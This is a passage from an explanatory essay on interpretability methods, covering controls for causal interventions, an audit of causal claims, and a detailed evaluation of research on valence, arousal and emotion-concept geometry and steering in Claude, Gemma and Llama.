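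It also doesn't remove the problem completely. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote the same paper's observation that linear maps sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that linear maps can also learn part of the task. An analyst can check for this by repeating the whole search on an untrained network.

### Controls for an intervention

A researcher who rotates the ring should also make a random change of the same size. Patching along a random direction is too weak a control, because in an activation with 2,304 entries that direction captures on average only 1/2,304 of the squared difference between two activations. The patch changes almost nothing, so any real direction will look impressive beside it. A harder control is to fit the circular probe to the days in a scrambled order and use that probe for the rotation. Edits to SAE features need a similar comparison,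 since even SAEs with frozen random parts had some success in causal editing.

The researcher should also check that the rotation leaves unrelated behavior unchanged. After Monday moves to Thursday's position, the model should still add two days for "two days after" and three for "three days after". It should still answer in the same language, and an unrelated question in the same prompt should get the same answer. If the rotation changes any of these, it may be disturbing the network more generally.

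Researchers also need to predict the size of the effect. Patching the whole activation at the same place is a natural reference because it involves no training. If the ring alone encodes the day, rotating it should have about the same effect as replacing the whole activation. A much smaller effect suggests that the day is also stored elsewhere, and a much larger one suggests that the rotation activated a dormant pathway. The reference effect can differ from the effect of changing the input. Tanyel and Ayvaz found a case in which patching two words at one layer had about 120% of the effect of changing the input, because the rest of the sentence still came from the original input.

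### An audit of causal claims

*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined whether researchers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For example, a patch that changes the output as predicted supports a particular mechanism only if it didn't open another pathway.

The audit covered ten well-known interpretability papers. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None included a test that could have shown an assumption to be false, though three had a partial check. Five treated a good score, such as a large patching effect, as if it established the causal claim, and three more did so partly. The other two, one of them by Makelov and colleagues, distinguished the score from the claim, and both were mainly about the weaknesses of existing methods.

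Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and one person classified them, so we can't tell from the figures how common the problem is. In a second audit, two people classified 30 papers using only the abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. They again found no section on assumptions, but they could hardly have found one without the main text, so this result adds almost no evidence. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had stated its assumptions at all.

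The proposal doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and to name the method that supports it. The main text should list the assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain what would change if it were false. For the ring of weekdays, one assumption is that the intervention doesn't activate a dormant pathway. Researchers can test this by comparing its effect with the effect of intervening on the whole activation. Another assumption is that no other method of calculation would shift the answers in the same way, which is false because addition would.

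## A case worked through: the geometry of emotion concepts in Claude and Gemma

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. They report matches in shape and in label, a set of ten clusters, and tests of whether the representations affect the model's behaviour. Other researchers have repeated parts of the work on open models, which makes it possible to check each match against rival explanations.

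The expected shape comes from psychology. Psychologists often describe an emotion by its valence (how pleasant it is) and its arousal (how activated or intense it is). Excitement and calm are both pleasant, but excitement is high in arousal and calm is low. In 1980 James Russell proposed the circumplex, a model in which emotions form a circle around these two axes.

### From stories to emotion vectors

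Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 emotion words and 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. For every combination, Claude wrote 12 short stories about a character with that emotion, which makes 205,200 stories. The instructions forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms. The researchers then recorded Claude's activations on each story, averaging from the 50th token onwards, and computed a vector for each emotion e:

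v(e) = average activation on stories about e − average over all emotions

To remove patterns unrelated to emotion, they ran PCA on activations from neutral dialogues. They then removed from the vectors the leading components that together explained half the variance in those activations. Most of their results come from one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

PCA on the 171 vectors produced the match in shape. The first component explained about 27% of the variance and the second about 14%. For the 45 words with human ratings from a 1977 study, positions on the first component correlated with rated valence at r = 0.81, and positions on the second with rated arousal at r = 0.66. The researchers also ran k-means with various numbers of clusters and presented the result for ten clusters, which Claude named.

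Sofroniew and colleagues don't regard this geometry as "particularly surprising". They expect a simple embedding model applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words, might show something similar. They treat the result as a sanity check on their vectors, and their main claim is that the vectors influence what Claude does. Someone else might still cite the geometry as evidence that Claude handles emotions as people do, and that argument needs checking.

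The first of the four claims, that the information is present, was hardly in doubt. Claude's own ratings of the same words correlated with the human ratings at 0.92 for valence and 0.90 for arousal. The geometry is more relevant to how the network organises this information.

### Chance is a poor explanation of the two correlations

The Anthropic study didn't include a label-shuffle test. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, ran one on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which was trained only to predict text and not to act as an assistant. Hollowell kept every setting that Anthropic had disclosed and generated new stories with the same version of Claude. Because the word list, the approximate layer and the choice of components came from the earlier study, Hollowell had much less freedom to search for a match, although the replication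 had no numerical threshold for success.

In Gemma, the first component correlated with valence at 0.72 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.85) and the second with arousal at 0.67 (0.48 to 0.80). Claude's values lie inside both intervals, so these figures give no evidence that the two models differ. The first component was almost uncorrelated with arousal (−0.13), and the second was almost uncorrelated with valence (−0.02).

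None of 5,000 random shuffles of the ratings produced a correlation as strong as either observed one, which gives a p-value of about 0.0002. The true rate under shuffling could be as high as 0.06%, using the rule of three (3/5,000) as a cautious upper bound. If a real valence axis would produce such a correlation with probability 0.8, the likelihood ratio against chance is at least 1,300.

That figure is probably too high, because many emotion words are near-synonyms. "Afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.987 in Gemma, and people presumably rate them alike too, so if a component separates fear from joy, each synonym counts as another match. With 45 independent words, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so 0.67 is more than four standard deviations above zero. If the words amounted to only ten independent groups, the standard deviation would be 0.33,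 and 0.67 would be only two standard deviations above zero. Shuffling whole groups of synonyms would be a fairer test.

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), a follow-up, covered six Gemma 2 models, a base and an instruction-tuned version at each of three sizes. The correlation with valence stayed between 0.71 and 0.78, while the correlation with arousal ranged from 0.36 to 0.67. The highest arousal correlation came from the base 27B model, the one used in the first replication. The study used the same stories for all six models, so the results are not six independent confirmations.

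### Arousal as the second axis

Gemma's arousal correlation of 0.67 is almost identical to Claude's 0.66, but Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated. The main analysis ran PCA on all 171 vectors and limited only the comparison with human ratings to 45 words. When Hollowell ran PCA on those 45 words alone, arousal moved off the second component. With random sets of 27 words, this happened about two-thirds of the time, and the median correlation was 0.43.

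This explains an apparent conflict with *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), in which Sun, Yan and colleagues studied 27 emotions. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a component that tracked valence at 0.89 but none that tracked arousal above 0.54.

The instability probably arises because Gemma's second and third components explain nearly the same share of the variance (13.4% and 11.6%). When two components are this close, a small change in the word list can rotate both of them within the plane they span.

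The same thing happens between layers. With the sign convention held fixed, the second component's correlation with arousal was 0.47 at layer 17, −0.41 at layer 26 and 0.67 at layer 31. Yet at layer 26 the best combination of the second and third components correlated with arousal at 0.71. Adding a component always improves the fit a little, but this improvement is large. Gemma seems to encode arousal at layer 26 in a direction that PCA doesn't isolate as a single component.

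The claim that Gemma encodes arousal therefore has much better support than the claim that arousal is the second axis of Gemma's emotion space, which depends on which 171 words the researchers chose and which layer they read. Sofroniew and colleagues mention that in Claude, too, arousal is spread over the second and third components in proportions that vary by layer.

The two correlations don't show that the emotions form a circle, since points filling a square could produce the same correlations. Sun and colleagues measured how circular the arrangement of emotions was by dividing the mean distance from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances. A perfect ring has no variation in distance, so its score is infinite. Points spread evenly over a filled disc score 2√2, or about 2.8. The published scores are 4.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.1 for Qwen3-8B and 2.8 for Qwen3-14B, so by this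 measure the arrangement in Qwen3-14B is no more like a ring than an evenly filled disc is.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, report that emotions form a V rather than a circle in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Neutral text lies at the point of the V, and pleasant and unpleasant emotions form the two arms. They note that psychologists increasingly prefer this shape because strong feelings of either kind tend to be high in arousal. Their statistical test compares the emotions' positions directly with human ratings, so it doesn't require choosing between the two shapes. The agreement was significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32 when tested against 2,000 shuffles of the labels, which is good evidence of a shared arrangement. A plot that looks like a circle or a V is weaker evidence for that shape if the researcher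 would have accepted either one.

### The ten families

The number ten has no weight as evidence, because the researchers chose it. Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that it matches any particular theory.

The names fit some clusters better than others, so a reader who saw only the ten names would think the clusters were more coherent than they are. "Competitive Pride" contains "proud" and "triumphant" but also "greedy" and "vengeful". "Fear and Overwhelm" has 41 members, including "amazed" and "disgusted", while "Playful Amusement" has two. "Infatuated" and "nostalgic" are both in "Despair and Shame".

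Cluster membership is more informative. Hollowell ran k-means on Gemma's vectors with 50 random seeds, and the adjusted Rand index between runs averaged 0.686, with a minimum of 0.467. Data without any clusters could give almost the same result. Cutting an evenly filled circle into ten equal arcs, as in the earlier example with seven, gives an average of 17/27, or 0.63, with a minimum of 0.44. Emotion vectors don't lie on a simple circle, so the comparison is rough, but an average of 0.686 is no reason to think that Gemma divides emotions into ten separate groups.

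Some of the groups have stable cores. Gemma's joy cluster contains all 20 words in Claude's, plus four more. All 17 of Gemma's anger words are among Claude's 25, and 27 of its 29 fear words are among Claude's 41. These counts follow from the published cluster sizes and overlaps. Random groups would almost never agree this well. The boundaries of other groups shift from run to run. On average, about three-quarters of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours belong to its own cluster, but the share is 95% for anger and 28% for a small cluster of fatigue words.

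These results fit a continuous space that is more crowded in some places than in others. Gemma's clusters match Claude's almost as well as they match each other (an average index of 0.66), so most of the difference between the models could come from the clustering method.

### How much comes from the text

To see what Gemma's layers contribute, Hollowell repeated the analysis on the model's input embeddings. The stories, the averaging and the removal of neutral components stayed the same:

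| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B, layer 31 | Gemma 2 27B, input embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component and valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Second component and arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

A correlation of 0.48 with 45 words would pass an ordinary significance test. If any significant correlation with valence counts as a "match", the embeddings already match before the first layer runs. The stories avoid the emotion words, so this correlation must come from the rest of the vocabulary, such as words for smiles or shaking hands. In the embeddings, the first component explains 23% of the variation in the valence ratings, and the layers raise this to 52%.

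Other parts of the geometry change less. The table of similarities between all pairs of emotions in the embeddings has a cosine similarity of 0.88 to the table at layer 31. The clusters in the embeddings agree with those at layer 31 about as well as the two least similar runs at layer 31 agree with each other.

Arousal looks like the exception, because the second component's correlation with it is only 0.18. But the embeddings might still encode arousal in some other direction, as layer 26 does, so the evidence doesn't establish Hollowell's conclusion that the network "has to build arousal for itself".

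Results from much simpler word vectors make this more plausible. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (Plisiecki, 2026) used GloVe, a set of static vectors computed from how often words occur together on the web, to predict human ratings of 13,915 English words. The predicted and actual ratings correlated at 0.73 for valence and 0.58 for arousal.

This 0.73 is not directly comparable with Gemma's 0.72, so their closeness doesn't show that the network adds nothing. Plisiecki fitted a regression to the human ratings, using the combination of 18 components for valence and 80 for arousal that best predicted them. Hollowell's PCA didn't use the ratings, and each correlation there involves a single component. The words also differ, since one study covers general vocabulary and the other 45 emotion words. Overfitting is a minor concern, because with so many words, 80 components of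 pure noise would explain only about 0.6% of the variance.

For a fair comparison, a researcher would fit the same regression to GloVe and Gemma on the same words, then test both on words left out of the fit. This test matters most when there are few words. With 27 emotions and ten components, an ordinary regression on random numbers would typically reach a correlation of about 0.6 on the words used to fit it. The GloVe result does show that word statistics alone contain a good deal of information about both valence and arousal.

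Psychology research from the 1950s also gives a reason to expect the first component. Psychologists had people rate all kinds of words on many scales and found that evaluation, which is close to valence, was among the main dimensions. A network trained on human text would probably place many sets of words along a good–bad axis, whether or not it had any special mechanism for emotions.

The stories are another possible source, because Claude wrote the ones used for both Claude and Gemma. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories per emotion and then read both sets. Valence reached at least 0.72 at the best layer in every combination. For arousal, the best layers reached 0.17 and 0.21 on the stories by Apertus, but 0.45 and 0.41 on those by Gemma. Much of the apparent strength of the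 arousal axis therefore depends on which stories the model reads.

The choice of layer mattered even for valence. For Gemma-4-E4B on the Apertus stories, the correlation peaked early, fell to almost zero by layer 18 of 42, and recovered only to about 0.2. Someone who had fixed the layer at two-thirds depth, as Hollowell did, would probably have reported a failure.

Hollowell also checked whether the geometry appears outside the stories by measuring how strongly the activity of each pair of emotion vectors correlated over 831,703 tokens of other text. These correlations tracked the cosine similarities between the vectors, with a correlation of 0.907. Most of this agreement may be automatic, because if activations varied equally in all directions, the correlation between any two vectors' activity would equal their cosine similarity, whatever the vectors stood for. Repeating the check with randomly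 rotated copies of the 171 vectors would show how much of the 0.907 has to do with emotion.

### Steering Claude's preferences

None of this shows that a network uses its emotion vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues tested for such use in several ways, including an experiment on preferences. They wrote 64 activities, from helping with poetry to helping someone commit fraud, and asked Claude to choose one from every pair. They used the choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating given to chess players. The scores ranged from 521 to 2,885.

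They then measured the activation of each emotion vector while Claude read about an activity. Activation along the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation along the "hostile" vector at −0.74. These correlations show that the vectors carry information about Claude's preferences, but not whether the preferences depend on that information.

For the causal test, the researchers split the activities in half, added an emotion vector to the activations on only one half, and had Claude choose again. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by an average of 212 Elo points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of being picked would rise to a 77% chance with "blissful" and fall to 15% with "hostile".

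Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with the correlation the researchers had measured beforehand. This is stronger evidence than the two examples because each vector came with its own prediction, and general damage from steering would not have raised some scores and lowered others in the predicted pattern. The 0.85 is somewhat inflated, since the researchers chose the vectors to cover both positive and negative correlations, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get.

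The strength of the steering complicates the interpretation. The researchers added vectors scaled to half the average length of an activation. Without steering, activations along the "blissful" vector ranged from −0.019 to 0.038 across the activities. If those values are on the same scale as the steering strength, the intervention was about nine times as large as the natural range. At this strength, Claude's description of defrauding elderly people turned into one about "making someone's day brighter". Claude may therefore have preferred some activities partly because steering changed how it understood them. At a strength of 0.3, it still recognised the fraud but called it delightful, which fits the intended interpretation better.

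Steering also had a strong effect only in the middle layers, even though the correlations with preference were about the same at all the layers tested. The information was clearly present in some layers where changing it made little difference, though a change in a late layer also has fewer layers left to affect.

The published description of this experiment does not mention a control using random directions. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) shows why one would help. In two small Qwen2.5 models that classify text as positive or negative, steering along a direction from unpleasant to pleasant emotions had less effect than steering along the strongest of 50 random directions. It had more effect than any of them only after the researchers removed components common in neutral text, a step the Anthropic study also used.

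Khan and colleagues also removed the whole space of emotion directions and compared the effect with that of removing random spaces, adjusted so that both removals changed the activations by about the same amount. Against this control, the emotion directions had a modest effect on sentiment accuracy. On tweets, removing the emotion space lowered accuracy by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing random spaces did in the two models. On film reviews, the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and they were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

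### Whether steering tests the two axes

The preference experiment tests single vectors. The 35 vectors differ in how pleasant their emotions are, so a network with one direction for "pleasant" and no arousal axis could produce the same pattern. In Anthropic's data, the more pleasant Claude rated an emotion, the more positively its vector's activity tended to correlate with preference (r = 0.76). The researchers conclude that this pleasantness, or valence, accounts for much of the relationship. The 0.85 correlation is therefore about as likely if valence alone matters as it is if the network has a two-axis map, which gives a likelihood ratio close to 1.

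A researcher could test the map by splitting each emotion vector into a part that lies in the plane of the first two components and a part that lies outside it. The plane accounts for only about 41% of the variance among Claude's vectors. If a vector's position on the map drives its effect on preferences, steering with the part inside the plane should reproduce most of that effect, and steering with the rest should do little.

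Sun and colleagues came closer by steering along the axes themselves. To get a vector for each of 27 emotions, they averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations on texts labelled with that emotion and subtracted the average for neutral texts. They also asked the model to rate the valence and arousal of the 27 emotion words. They then used regression on the leading components of the emotion vectors to find the direction that best matched each set of ratings, and made the two directions perpendicular.

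They steered the model in 12 directions within this plane, 30 degrees apart, while it answered 130 emotionally neutral prompts. A separate model scored the valence and arousal of each answer on scales from 1 to 5. At full strength, steering toward the two ends of the valence axis changed valence by +0.75 and −0.73. Steering toward the two ends of the arousal axis changed arousal by +0.50 and −0.16, with little effect on valence.

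Steering towards pleasantness raised arousal by 0.49, almost as much as steering along the arousal axis did, and steering towards unpleasantness raised it by 0.22. If the axes were independent, neither would have changed arousal. Sun and colleagues point out that people also rate very pleasant and very unpleasant language as more arousing. This explanation is reasonable, and it fits the V shape better than the circle.

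The experiment shows that Llama has a direction for arousal that can change the tone of its text largely independently of valence, which the preference experiment in Claude did not test. But the researchers found this direction by fitting ratings, so its success doesn't support the claim that arousal is the second principal component. The direction also predicts human arousal ratings of single words poorly. Across 44,728 words, the correlation was no more than 0.23, compared with 0.71 for valence.

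Steering along two axes doesn't test the circle either, because a network with two unrelated directions would respond the same way. The equivalent of rotating the weekdays would be to take activations from texts about many emotions, turn them all by the same angle in the plane, and predict the new emotion in each case. A quarter turn in one direction might change anger into excitement and calm into sadness. If the predictions held for only a few emotions, or only at strengths far beyond normal activity, that would count against the map.

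### The weight of each match

These results give little support to the fourth claim, that the network works as people do. The human ratings describe what emotion words mean to people, and a network can learn those meanings from text without sharing the processes behind human emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that Claude's vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, whichever character it belongs to, whereas a person who receives bad news stays sad for a while. The researchers leave open whether Claude tracks lasting states in some other way.

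The ratings below are judgements about how far each result should move someone who was undecided. In claims about use, "way" means the two-axis map or the set of families, unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Result | The information is present | The network organises it this way | The network uses it this way | The network works as people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component tracks valence | Strong | Strong, with text as a likely source | Very weak | Very weak |
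| Second component tracks arousal | Moderate | Weak, because it depends on the words, layer and stories | Very weak | Very weak |
| There are ten clusters | None | None | None | None |
| Clusters have similar members in Claude and Gemma | Strong | Moderate for the cores of joy, anger and fear, weak for the boundaries | Very weak | Very weak |
| Steering with 35 vectors shifts preferences as predicted | Moderate | Very weak for two axes | Strong for an effect of valence, very weak for the map | Weak |
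| Steering along fitted axes changes the tone of text | Moderate | Moderate for two partly separate directions, none for a circle | Moderate for the directions in Llama, untested there for the circle | Weak |
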